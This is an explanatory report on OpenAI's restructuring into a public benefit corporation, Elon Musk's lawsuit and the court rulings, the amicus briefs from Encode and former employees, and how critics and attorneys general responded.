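# TechCrunch's coverage of OpenAI's for-profit restructuring and Elon Musk's lawsuit

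## What did OpenAI plan to change, and how did TechCrunch cover it?

OpenAI, the company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a charity. In 2019 the charity set up a business and kept control of it. Elon Musk, who had helped found the charity and left its board in 2018, sued in 2024 over its shift toward profit. Later that year OpenAI's leaders planned to end the charity's control of the business. TechCrunch, a technology news site, reported on the plan and the lawsuit up to May 2026, when a jury found that Musk had sued too late.

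Much of the argument was about nonprofit control, meaning the charity's legal power to direct the business, especially by choosing its board. This power is separate from share ownership. A charity can own billions of dollars of a company's stock and have no say in who runs it, or choose the whole board while owning a small part of the stock.

### The charity and the capped-profit company

OpenAI's founders incorporated it in Delaware as a nonprofit. It had no shareholders, so the directors filled board seats themselves and nobody could draw a profit. The directors' legal duty was to the charity's purpose, which was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity", rather than to advance "the private gain of any person". *Not for Private Gain* (Hedley, Gandhi, Calvin and colleagues, 2025), an open letter against the 2024 plan, quotes this wording from the articles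 of incorporation as amended in 2020. By AGI, OpenAI means a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

The founders were worried about Google, whose subsidiary DeepMind then led the field. In a May 2015 email that Hedley and colleagues reproduce, Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that it would be good for someone other than Google to develop advanced AI first. He imagined technology that "belongs to the world via some sort of nonprofit", built by people on startup-like pay.

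Donations to OpenAI fell far short of its ambitions. In an April 2025 court filing, OpenAI (2025) said that Musk alone had pledged $1 billion. But when it published its restructuring plan, OpenAI (2024) said it had received $137 million in cash donations in total, less than a third of it from Musk. By 2019, its leaders thought they would need about $10 billion.

Their answer was a partnership called OpenAI LP, which OpenAI (2019) described as a "capped-profit" company. The nonprofit ran it as general partner, so the nonprofit's board also governed the company. Investors and employees were limited partners, who shared in the returns but could not direct the business. In March 2019 the board had eight members, three of them OpenAI employees. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at one time, and those who did could not vote on decisions, such as payouts, where the investors'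 interests might conflict with the mission.

The cap limited each investor's return to a multiple of the money they put in. The multiple was 100 for the first round, so someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds. Investors and employees also agreed in writing that the company's duty to its Charter, a published statement of principles, came before their returns, even if they lost their whole stake. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no rights to AGI technology under its contract.

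The board used its power in November 2023 to dismiss Altman, but he returned within five days, with a reconstituted board. The nonprofit had real control but could lose it quickly. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) noted that questions about governance dogged Altman's fundraising from then on.

### The plan of December 2024

Reuters first reported in September 2024 that OpenAI wanted to make its business independent of the nonprofit, according to a later Reuters story that ThePrint carried. On December 27, OpenAI detailed its plan to turn the capped-profit company into a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. A Delaware PBC can pay dividends to its shareholders, whereas in California law the same term means a kind of charity.

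OpenAI said the PBC would "run and control" the business. The nonprofit would exchange its interest in the capped-profit company for PBC shares, at a value set by independent financial advisers. The nonprofit would then hire its own staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

OpenAI did not say who would choose the PBC's board. In an ordinary stock corporation the shareholders elect the directors, which would have left the nonprofit with only the votes its shares carried. The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024) reported that Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of AI policy, named the distribution of voting rights as one of the unanswered questions. OpenAI also did not say what would happen to the caps on returns, though it promised investors "conventional terms". According to Fortune (2024),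 both the caps and the special treatment of AGI were likely to change. The directors' duty would certainly change, from putting the mission first to weighing it against the interests of shareholders and other stakeholders.

OpenAI wanted to restructure mainly to raise more money. Rivals were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI, and investors at that scale wanted conventional equity and, in OpenAI's phrase, "less structural bespokeness". The company also complained that its structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of those who financed the mission. In court, it added that every significant competitor could offer employees ordinary stock.

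Some of OpenAI's funding depended on the restructuring. Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024) reported that OpenAI closed a $6.6 billion round on October 2, 2024, at a $157 billion valuation, and that investors could ask for their money back if it did not complete its shift to a for-profit structure within two years. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, also described a promise to become a more traditional for-profit company in that time. A second conditional round followed by the spring of 2025, and Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* put the total that investors might reclaim at $26.6 billion, plus interest.

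Obsolete described the investors' condition as shedding nonprofit control. In the narrower version in OpenAI's own court filing, which Hedley and colleagues quote, investors could redeem their money if the company failed to "simplify its capital structure". Removing the profit caps would do that, but it is much less obvious that the nonprofit also had to give up choosing the board. The letter's signatories complained that OpenAI had never explained the connection, and on the public evidence they were right. The funding terms explain why OpenAI wanted ordinary shares, but they don't by themselves show that it had to end nonprofit control.

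### Why control mattered to people worried about safety

OpenAI's leaders had said that AGI could cause grievous harm. If so, someone may one day have to delay a product or stop a project at great cost to investors. People concerned with AI safety wanted that decision to rest with directors whose first duty was to the public. Hedley and colleagues, a group that included former OpenAI employees, law professors and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, made this case in detail. Under the existing structure, the directors could forgo profit entirely if the mission required it, and the attorneys general could enforce the directors' duty. In a PBC, only shareholders could sue over the balance between profit and purpose, and they have an obvious interest in favoring profit.

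For example, OpenAI had promised in its Charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to building AGI first. A charity can keep such a promise, but a company with ordinary shareholders might find it very hard to do so. OpenAI had not said whether the PBC would be bound by it.

Altman had made a similar case for the old structure when he testified to Congress in May 2023. He listed nonprofit control, the profit caps and a majority-independent board among the features that kept OpenAI focused on its long-term mission. The signatories wanted to know what had changed in the sixteen months between his testimony and the plan becoming public. They also rejected the idea that a good price could make up for losing control. They compared the plan to a charity for the safe development of nuclear technology selling its control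 of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works.

OpenAI could reasonably answer that its Charter also said it must be at the cutting edge to influence AGI, and that a nonprofit controls very little if its company has run out of money. The signatories replied that this assumes humanity is better off if OpenAI wins the race, and they listed reasons to doubt it, including reports of rushed safety tests and a broken promise to give a fifth of its computing power to safety research. But if the reports are accurate, those lapses happened while the nonprofit was in control, so they are reasons to distrust nonprofit control as well as OpenAI's management. The signatories partly conceded this by asking for a board with more independence, staff and expertise, in addition to continued nonprofit control. They objected that OpenAI was trying to drop a higher standard it had committed itself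 to, but they did not claim that a commercial company could never build AGI responsibly.

Brundage feared that a rich but separate nonprofit would let the PBC become a "normal company". He thought the mission should shape everyday decisions about prices and safety measures.

### What the attorneys general could do

A charitable trust is a legal duty to use donated assets only for the charitable purpose donors gave them for. It does not require a separate organization. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General's Guide for Charities*, in an edition from Xavier Becerra's tenure, describes a trust as a relationship in which one party holds property for another's benefit. A trust is charitable when its purpose is public. The guide also warns founders that a charity's assets are irrevocably dedicated to charity, so the directors can close the charity but cannot take the assets back.

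Whether OpenAI held its assets under such a trust was in dispute. In a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) rejected the claim that it had breached a "purported charitable trust".

In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Attorney General Kathleen Jennings opened a review of OpenAI's plans on October 9, 2024, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Axios' *OpenAI's for-profit plan questioned by Delaware Attorney General* (2024) reported that she asked to see the terms of any deal before it closed, so that charitable assets would not pass to private interests "without due consideration". Her power to challenge a deal she thought unlawful gave her leverage. A year later, she let a revised plan proceed, with conditions.

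California's attorney general can investigate the diversion of charitable assets and sue to recover them. He can also ask a court to remove a charity's directors or dissolve it. A charity formed in California needs his written consent before it converts into a business. That rule does not apply directly to OpenAI's charity, which is a Delaware corporation, but his general oversight covers out-of-state charities that hold property or employ people in California. The extent of that oversight was also disputed, and OpenAI's May 2025 letter mentions arguments about the scope of the office's authority and which state's law should govern.

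These powers are discretionary. In April 2025 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, declined to join Musk's suit. He concluded that Musk had not shown how doing so would benefit the public, according to *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, a Reuters story carried by Fidelity. Bonta continued his own review of the plan.

### TechCrunch's coverage

TechCrunch followed the dispute mainly through news reports on particular filings, announcements and days in court. Kyle Wiggers wrote several of the early ones. Reuters first reported the plan, and Axios first revealed the Delaware attorney general's letter. Other outlets cited TechCrunch on Musk's request for an injunction, including The Decoder, a site that covers AI, which credited it by name.

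The list gives the main subjects and the type of source used for each. Dates up to May 2025 show when the event happened, while the two articles from the trial are listed by publication date.

- November 29, 2024: Musk's lawyers ask for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would halt the restructuring until the case is decided. Source: a court filing.
- December 2024: Encode, an AI policy nonprofit, offers an amicus brief, an argument from someone who is not a party to the case. Source: a court filing.
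- April 11, 2025: twelve former OpenAI employees offer a brief of their own. Source: a court filing.
- May 5, 2025: OpenAI announces that the nonprofit will keep control after all. Source: a company post.
- April 30, 2026: Tim Fernholz, "Elon Musk testifies that xAI trained Grok on OpenAI models". Source: testimony in court.
- May 6, 2026: Connie Loizos, "How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman". Source: the account of Brockman, OpenAI's president.

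A court filing is strong evidence of what a party alleged, but much weaker evidence of what happened. In its short item on the injunction request, The Decoder pointed to early communications in which Musk had supported a for-profit model, which his lawyers would not be expected to mention. The article on Musk's departure calls for the same caution, because Brockman was one of the people Musk was suing.

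## What did Musk, Encode and the former employees argue in court?

Musk first sued OpenAI in a state court in San Francisco on February 29, 2024, according to his *Plaintiff Elon Musk’s Motion for Peremptory Challenge to Judge Ethan P. Schulman*, a request for a different judge. OpenAI suspected that he wanted to learn about its technology through discovery, the process by which each side can demand the other's internal documents. It asked the court to supervise his demands closely, Fortune (2024) reported. Musk dropped the state case that June. On August 5, Musk (2024) filed an 83-page complaint in federal court against Altman, Brockman and several OpenAI companies.

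In November, Musk added Microsoft as a defendant. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, and xAI, the AI company he had started in 2023, joined him as plaintiffs. The case now included twenty-six claims, some of them more about competition between AI companies than about charity.

The request for a preliminary injunction followed on November 29. Musk and Zilis (2024), in *Plaintiffs’ Notice of Motion and Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, joined by xAI, wanted the judge to stop OpenAI and the other defendants from:

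- making or enforcing agreements with investors not to fund competitors such as xAI;
- sharing directors between OpenAI and Microsoft, or benefiting from confidential information gained that way;
- converting the nonprofit into a for-profit enterprise, or transferring its material assets;
- having the nonprofit do business with companies in which a defendant had a material financial interest.

Only the request about conversion directly concerned the restructuring. Musk's lawyers wrote it a month before OpenAI published its plan. They described the nonprofit itself as becoming a business, but the published plan did not propose that.

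### The charitable-trust argument

Musk's case against the conversion rested on the claim that his donations had created a charitable trust. His lawyers argued it in roughly these steps:

1. California law applies. OpenAI's founders incorporated the nonprofit in Delaware, but a California appeals court held in 1978 that a charity based in the state cannot escape its law by incorporating elsewhere.
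2. A trust arises when a donor shows an intention to create one and hands over property for a charitable purpose. Cash counts as property, and a corporation can be the trustee.
3. Musk showed that intention. He gave on the understanding that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and develop safe, largely open-source AI. On September 20, 2017, he told the other founders to leave and start something themselves or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", and said he would stop paying until they committed to it. Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Musk then gave at least another $10.275 million.
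4. A donor can go to court to enforce such terms. The lawyers relied on a 2005 case in which a foundation had given $1 million for a professorship at UCLA's medical school. The court let it sue when the university appointed someone who did not meet its conditions.
5. Converting to a for-profit would break the terms, and reversing a completed conversion would be so costly that the judge should stop it before trial.

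As an alternative, the lawyers argued that the donations formed a contract with conditions. Either way, Musk had to show what he and the founders had agreed, and he had no signed document.

### How much Musk gave

The court record contains different figures for Musk's donations. At a hearing in February 2025, the judge used the round number of $45 million, and in March she wrote of "undisputed $44+ million donations". Her later *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, which followed a hearing in January 2026, put the total at about $38 million.

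The lower figure, about $38 million, is better supported because it comes from evidence gathered in discovery. According to the judge's breakdown, Musk paid $12.7 million for OpenAI's office space between September 2016 and September 2020, and gave about $25 million in quarterly payments of $5 million during 2016 and 2017. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that Musk later testified to roughly $38 million. The extra $6 million or $7 million in the higher figure might be gifts in kind, since his lawyers wrote of "cash and other property", but that is a guess. Both figures fit OpenAI's statement that Musk gave less than a third of its $137 million in cash donations.

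The timing of the gifts matters more to the legal argument than the gap between the totals. If Musk gave about $10 million after his September 2017 email, he had already given close to three quarters of the money when he wrote it. For the earlier gifts, he had to rely on vaguer messages. In June 2015, for example, Altman outlined a nonprofit working "for the good of the world", and Musk answered, "Agree on all." This exchange shows that the two men shared a purpose, but it is much weaker evidence that Musk had made his gifts conditional on OpenAI's corporate form.

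### OpenAI's replies

OpenAI mainly answered that nobody had made Musk a binding promise. Its lawyers pointed out that he had no contract or gift agreement, and they denied that Altman, Brockman or OpenAI had solicited his money subject to any such commitment. Law360's *OpenAI Judge Rips Musk's 'Broad' Bid To Block For-Profit* reported that the judge also pressed this point at the February hearing, asking why anyone would give $45 million without a written contract. Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said that Musk had been close to Altman and that there were emails and text messages.

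OpenAI later argued that Musk had given up any interest he might have had in the money because he donated it through intermediaries. He gave first through YC.org, a charity that received donations for OpenAI until OpenAI had its own tax exemption, and then through donor-advised funds. Such a fund takes legal ownership of a gift, and the donor can only advise on where it goes. The judge let Musk's claim go to trial anyway.

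OpenAI also said that Musk had wanted a for-profit himself, and made that claim the title of a post in December 2024. The evidence is mixed. In 2017 the founders worried that donations would never pay for AGI. According to the judge's later summary, Altman, Brockman and their co-founder Ilya Sutskever seemed to want a commercial arm alongside the nonprofit, while Musk suggested attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, as its "cash cow". Yet she also found that Musk insisted throughout these talks that OpenAI remain a "philanthropic endeavor". He was willing to tie OpenAI to a commercial company, which makes it harder to believe that he objected to profit on principle. But a donor can consider changing the terms of a gift and still expect the recipient to be bound by them.

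OpenAI also questioned Musk's motives. Musk owned a competitor, and OpenAI wrote that he "should be competing in the marketplace rather than the courtroom", as ARY News reported. On February 10, 2025, less than two weeks after the hearing on the injunction, Musk's lawyer sent OpenAI's board an offer from a group of buyers to acquire all of OpenAI's assets for $97.375 billion. OpenAI told the judge that the offer was inconsistent with Musk's claim that the assets must stay where they were. Musk's lawyers called the offer "entirely irrelevant". On April 9, OpenAI filed counterclaims accusing Musk of using bad-faith tactics to slow its business.

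Musk's motives could not show whether a trust existed, because a donor may have been promised something even if he later becomes a competitor. But they made him an awkward advocate for people who opposed the restructuring over safety concerns.

### The order of March 2025

Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge in Oakland, California, who was hearing the case, denied the injunction on March 4 in her *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). To win an injunction, a plaintiff normally has to show that he will probably win the case, that he will suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, that the balance of hardship favors him, and that the injunction would serve the public. In her court, a strong showing on one point can make up for a weaker showing on another.

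The judge called Musk's chance of winning on the conversion "a toss-up". She found the emails "highly suggestive" and rejected OpenAI's position that there was no evidence of commitments to him. But she found that the emails were not enough to justify such an unusual remedy, especially given signs that he had once considered making OpenAI for-profit himself.

The judge found the other three tests much more favorable to Musk, provided that a trust existed. In that case, preventing a breach would serve the public, and the balance would "certainly tip" his way because Altman and Brockman had renounced any intention of using OpenAI to enrich themselves. She also agreed that the public suffers irreparable harm when its money pays for a nonprofit's conversion into a business, but she thought Musk's own offer to buy the assets undermined his claim of such harm.

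Musk's other requests failed for separate reasons. As evidence of the alleged pressure on investors, xAI had offered mainly news articles and no statement from an investor, and it had still raised more than $11 billion. The two people accused of linking the boards of OpenAI and Microsoft had left OpenAI's board before Musk brought that claim. The law on self-dealing required Musk or Zilis to be a current member of the nonprofit, and neither was.

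After denying all the requests, Gonzalez Rogers offered to hold a trial on the conversion that fall, perhaps with the related contract claims. She thought the full case would not be ready until 2027 or 2028. Meyer (2025), in *Why Elon Musk may yet prevail*, and lawyers who read the order as a partial win drew attention to this offer. According to NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025), Joseph Grundfest of Stanford took the judge to mean that there "might well be a charitable trust" and a serious flaw in OpenAI's plan, but that she needed more evidence. Observers could infer little from the denial, since she rarely granted such requests. O'Brien and Ortutay (2025) noted that she had last granted one in a dispute between Apple and the game company Epic.

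Opponents of the restructuring also had hope because the attorneys general of California and Delaware could try to enforce the purpose written into the charity's founding documents. The judge's doubt was about Musk's emails, which the attorneys general didn't need, and she had quoted the founding documents when she considered the public interest.

Still, the judge had not found the plan unlawful. Her favorable remarks all depended on the existence of a trust, which she had left open. She did accept, for the purposes of the motion, that a donor had standing, the right to bring a claim.

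### Encode's brief

Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for safe AI, asked to file a brief on the injunction on December 27, 2024, within about a day of OpenAI publishing its plan. It described itself as a network of more than a thousand volunteers in forty countries, and it had co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of advanced AI. Encode's *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024) supported only the part of Musk's motion against the restructuring and took no position on his antitrust claims or Altman's alleged self-dealing. Musk's side consented to the brief, but OpenAI and Microsoft did not. Law360 lists a written opposition from Microsoft among the case documents.

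Encode began its argument with the public interest in safe AI. It quoted a statement, signed by Altman and others, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It added that people can want AI to be safe without believing in that risk, and cited a 2023 Pew survey in which 52 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life.

Encode argued that OpenAI's "fiduciary duty to humanity" would disappear if it became a public benefit corporation (PBC). Under Delaware law, the people who run a charity have a special duty to advance its charitable goals, but a PBC's stated public benefit does not give its directors a duty to the public. Encode also doubted that a PBC could lawfully keep the Charter's promise to help a safer rival.

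The brief also drew on a text message that OpenAI had published to embarrass Musk. In the message, from October 2022, Altman wrote that the capped-profit structure "lets the board cancel all equity if needed for safety". This power is far stronger than a vote against a product launch, because a board that could wipe out investors' stakes would not have to worry about their objections in an emergency. Encode said the board could not keep this power after the restructuring, and investors who wanted ordinary shares seem unlikely to have accepted it.

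Encode's last argument was that control of OpenAI was itself a charitable asset, and that no sum could compensate the nonprofit for giving it up. OpenAI had told investors that money might have an uncertain role in a world with AGI, and Altman had said that AGI would "get built exactly once". The argument depends on accepting these predictions. Someone who expects AGI to be an important but ordinary technology could reasonably think that enough money would compensate the nonprofit for losing control.

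Encode published statements of support two days later. In the release from Encode (2024), Geoffrey Hinton said that OpenAI had made many safety promises and received tax and other benefits as a nonprofit. He said that letting it "tear all of that up when it becomes inconvenient" would send a very bad message to others in the field. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that the board was giving up its ability to stop OpenAI from exposing humanity to existential risk, and with it the board's reason for existing. Hinton and Russell endorsed the effort publicly but were not parties to the brief. Encode announced in the release that it had "filed an amicus brief today" and did not mention needing the court's permission. However, the filing carries the earlier date and is titled as a proposed brief.

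Gonzalez Rogers accepted Encode's brief but did not mention it in her March order, and it probably had little effect on the result. The brief was almost entirely about the public interest, where Musk's case was already fairly strong. The question that could have gone either way was what the founders had promised Musk between 2015 and 2017, and Encode had no evidence about that.

### The former employees' brief

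The twelve former employees who came forward on April 11, 2025, had worked at OpenAI at various times between 2018 and 2024, and most had held jobs in AI safety or policy. They included Steven Adler, Jacob Hilton and Gretchen Krueger. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, represented them.

The former employees said that nonprofit control was not a formality but a key reason they and many colleagues had joined OpenAI, according to Neowin's *Former OpenAI employees back Elon Musk's lawsuit over company restructure*. NBC San Diego quoted their argument that if the nonprofit agreed to give up its controlling role, "that would fundamentally violate its mission". On this view, control was part of the charity's purpose, so its directors could not trade it for money to spend on other good causes.

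The former employees' account helps show that OpenAI's commitment was more than a private understanding with one rich donor. But Musk gave most of his funding before 2018, when the first of them joined, so they had little basis for saying what Altman had promised him.

Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to its rival Anthropic, wrote in a three-page declaration that Altman "was a person of low integrity who had directly lied to employees", according to *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025). The alleged lie was about agreements that barred departing staff from criticizing OpenAI for life. Employees who refused to sign risked losing equity they had already earned. According to Futurism, Altman told a staff meeting that he had not known about the clause, and Vox then published leaked documents showing that he had signed off on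 it.

Markov concluded that Altman was probably also lying about other things, including his commitment to OpenAI's Charter. He called the Charter "a smoke screen" that attracted idealistic people and placed no real check on the company. The documents give some support to his complaint about the exit agreements, but his conclusion about the Charter is an inference from that episode that needs other evidence to establish it. He worked for a competitor, but he told Goldman that much of his savings was in OpenAI equity and that he could lose a lot of money if Musk won.

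OpenAI did not respond directly to the allegations about Altman. It said that "our nonprofit isn't going anywhere" and that its mission would stay the same. It also said it was adopting the same structure as xAI and Anthropic, where some of the signatories worked. OpenAI's assurance that the nonprofit would continue to exist did not answer the former employees' brief, because they were worried about whether it would remain in charge.

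News outlets differed on whether the group had filed a brief or only asked to file one. Slashdot's *Ex-OpenAI Staffers File Amicus Brief Opposing the Company's For-Profit Transition*, a short item based on TechCrunch's report, opens by calling it a "proposed amicus brief". Goldman and NBC San Diego were clearer, writing that the group had asked the court's permission. Reuters' *Group of ex-OpenAI employees back Musk's lawsuit to halt OpenAI restructure* (2025) said that they had "filed a legal brief", and The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them* said that they had "submitted an amicus brief". If Slashdot kept TechCrunch's wording, TechCrunch was more careful than Reuters and The Decoder, at least below the headline. Slashdot's item is less precise about the restructuring, which it describes as a conversion "from a nonprofit to a for-profit corporation", while the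 brief was mainly about who would control OpenAI's business.

Gonzalez Rogers refused to accept the former employees' proposed brief, in a footnote to an order that Midpage's *Musk v. Altman* (2025) dates to May 1. She said the brief contained factual assertions and did not help her understand the legal issues she had to decide. She was then ruling on motions to dismiss, where a judge generally assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they add up to a valid claim. Testimony from outsiders is of little use for that, however credible it is. The court may have accepted Encode's brief because it offered a legal argument while the injunction was still undecided. The judge made no finding on whether the former employees, or Markov, were telling the truth.

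## What did OpenAI reverse in May 2025, and did it satisfy safety advocates?

On May 5, 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the business after all. The business would still become a PBC with the same mission as the nonprofit, and the nonprofit would be "a large shareholder". Bret Taylor, the chair of the nonprofit's board, told reporters that the nonprofit would choose the PBC's directors. At first these would probably be the nonprofit's own board members, according to *OpenAI’s CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control* (O'Brien and Beaty, 2025). Taylor declined to say how large the nonprofit's stake would be.

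OpenAI also confirmed that it would remove the limits on investors' returns. Altman told employees that the caps had made sense when one AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but not in a world of many strong competitors. This is a weak argument, because if competition makes hundredfold returns unlikely, the caps cost investors little unless OpenAI becomes enormously profitable anyway. His other reason, that ordinary stock is simpler, is more convincing.

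### Did OpenAI reverse course?

TechCrunch used the word "reverses" in its headline. O'Brien and Beaty wrote that OpenAI was "reversing course", as did Shibu (2025) in *‘Our Mission Remains the Same’*. The word is fair for nonprofit control, since the December plan would have let the PBC run itself, but misleading for the restructuring as a whole, most of which went ahead. The table draws on a comparison in Not For Private Gain (2025), a letter that organizers of the April open letter sent to the attorneys general on May 12.

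| | Structure since 2019 | December 2024 plan | May 2025 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the business | Capped-profit company | PBC | PBC |
| Nonprofit's power | Full management control | None beyond its shares | "Control", not defined |
| Directors' duty | Mission first | Balance mission and profit | Balance, by default |
| Investors' returns | Capped | Caps reportedly to go | No caps |
| Who would govern AGI | The nonprofit | The PBC, by default | The PBC, by default |
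| Promise to help a safer rival | In force | Unknown | Unknown |

Even the nonprofit's control was going to change. Until then it had managed the business through a wholly owned subsidiary, which gave it much more power than a shareholder who elects a company's directors. The directors make the decisions, and the shareholder can usually only replace them. Wired reported that the nonprofit would be able to remove directors, but Bloomberg reported that this was undecided.

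Investors seemed content, and Altman said that the Japanese company SoftBank still intended to invest up to $30 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures as public benefit corporation under non-profit control* (2025). This supports the view that OpenAI could have offered investors ordinary shares all along without ending nonprofit control. Microsoft, which had put $13.75 billion into OpenAI, had not yet agreed and was still negotiating its share of the new company, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Backtracks, Says Nonprofit Will Retain Control* (2025).

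### The pressure before the announcement

OpenAI attributed the change to "civic leaders" and its discussions with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The Delaware Department of Justice later said the change followed "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. Their influence is plausible, since both could go to court over the plan.

Altman told reporters that Musk's lawsuit had nothing to do with the decision. Oreskovic (2025), in *OpenAI’s retreat from shedding its nonprofit control raises new questions*, replied, "Sure." The sarcasm has some basis. In February, a week after Musk's offer for OpenAI's assets, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, which could help fend off a hostile takeover. If that report was right, then two months before the open letter OpenAI already had a business reason to leave the nonprofit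 in charge.

The open letter, *Not For Private Gain*, went to both attorneys general on April 17. Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, counted more than thirty experts among the signatories, including nine former OpenAI employees. The published list has ten if you count Page Hedley, the lead signatory, who worked there in 2017 and 2018. Three signatories were Nobel laureates: Hinton and the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz. Lessig, who represented the former employees in Musk's case, signed too, as did several of his clients.

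The signatories asked the attorneys general to stop the restructuring as planned and to make OpenAI explain it. They put thirteen questions, including whether the board had considered alternatives and whether any director stood to receive shares. They also asked for six lasting protections:

- OpenAI's leaders should have a legal duty to the mission.
- Profit, and winning the race to AGI, should come second to it.
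- The attorneys general, at least, should be able to enforce that duty.
- Investors' profits should stay capped, with the excess going to the public's benefit.
- OpenAI should keep its promise to stop competing with a safer project and help it.
- AGI should belong to the nonprofit or a similar body.

The May announcement guaranteed none of these, and it openly abandoned the caps.

A separate coalition of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations had petitioned Bonta on April 9. Its *Petition for Attorney General Action* accused OpenAI's nonprofit of letting its charitable assets be "diverted for private profit". OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), sent ten days after the May announcement, dismissed the accusation as based on "serious misconceptions".

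### How critics judged the new plan

The warmest response from OpenAI's critics was a cautious one. In their May 12 letter, Hedley, Nathan Calvin of Encode and three colleagues said they were "encouraged", because the nonprofit's board had shown that it would listen. They thought OpenAI could simplify its shares and still put the mission first. But Hedley also told a Politico podcast that the change did "not seem at all like a victory", according to Bye, in *Who will ‘control’ OpenAI?*

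Their main worry was the directors' legal duty. If the nonprofit fired the PBC's directors for putting profit ahead of safety, their replacements would have the same duty to balance profit against the mission, and might feel bound to make the same choice. This probably overstates the problem. As ProMarket (2025) pointed out, a PBC's management has wide discretion over how it pursues its public purpose, so the nonprofit could appoint people who would give safety a great deal of weight. But the same discretion protects directors who give safety very little weight, and the letter's signatories knew of no reported case in which a shareholder had enforced a Delaware PBC's purpose.

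Hedley, Calvin and their colleagues therefore proposed a two-part test for real control. First, the PBC's founding certificate had to put the mission above every other interest. Second, the nonprofit had to be able to enforce that priority, with at least the powers it held over the capped-profit company, including the power to fire both executives and directors. Otherwise, OpenAI would need an outside enforcement system as strong as the attorneys general's oversight.

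Calvin told Bye that if the nonprofit merely appointed directors and the PBC ran things, this was "not really non-profit control in the meaningful sense". Rose Chan Loui, who directs UCLA's program on nonprofit law, wanted the nonprofit to have most of the votes and additional contractual rights, such as a veto over some decisions or authority over future AGI. A veto could be quicker and more precise than replacing the board, which may come too late if a dangerous product is already out. She also wanted limits on investors' right to sue if OpenAI did not maximize their profit.

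Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, thought the nonprofit's legal powers were irrelevant. He said it had done "nothing discernible" to restrain the business, so there was no reason to expect it to start. He wanted the existing nonprofit dissolved and the business made independent after paying fair value, probably close to $100 billion, to a new charity. His claim about the past is too strong, since the board dismissed Altman in 2023, but Altman's quick return supports Weissman's broader point that a board can have legal authority and be unable to use it. But Weissman's remedy would give up that authority entirely, which the open letter's signatories opposed at any price.

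Musk's lawyer, Toberoff, objected on different grounds. He called the announcement "a transparent dodge" because charitable assets would still benefit Altman, investors and Microsoft. Stronger safety powers for the nonprofit would not address that objection, which was to private parties profiting from the assets. OpenAI replied by repeating its charge that Musk was suing in bad faith.

### The subpoenas to critics

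While the attorneys general reviewed the new plan, OpenAI used Musk's lawsuit to demand documents from some of its critics. In early August it subpoenaed Encode and, personally, Encode's general counsel, Calvin, according to Krietzberg (2025) in *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield*. Calvin wrote that a sheriff's deputy arrived as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner.

OpenAI wanted any documents about Musk's involvement in founding Encode, and any communications with Musk or Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg, whom Musk had reportedly tried to bring into his bid for OpenAI. thezvi's *OpenAI #15* quotes a report in which Calvin said that no such documents existed. Calvin went public in October, after California had passed SB 53, an AI safety law that Encode had helped draft. He accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics and imply that Musk was behind them all. According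 to The Decoder, he said that Musk did not fund Encode and that "we’ve never spoken to him".

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that subpoenas are a normal way to gather information in a lawsuit. He argued that Encode had chosen to support Musk in court and had not fully disclosed its funding, so OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with people who had a commercial interest in harming OpenAI.

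This is a reasonable explanation for asking about Musk's money, since secret payments to OpenAI's critics could have been evidence of the bad faith OpenAI alleged, but it doesn't explain some of the other demands well. Fortune (2025) reported that one critic said he was asked for what amounted to a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about the restructuring. Such a list would reveal a lot about the opposition to OpenAI's plans but very little about who paid for it. None of this proves that OpenAI meant to intimidate anyone, but a small nonprofit could reasonably find such a demand intimidating.

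### The restructuring of October 2025

OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28, 2025, after both attorneys general agreed not to object. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26 percent in the PBC, worth $130 billion, according to San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025) reported that Microsoft received 27 percent, and employees and other investors hold the rest.

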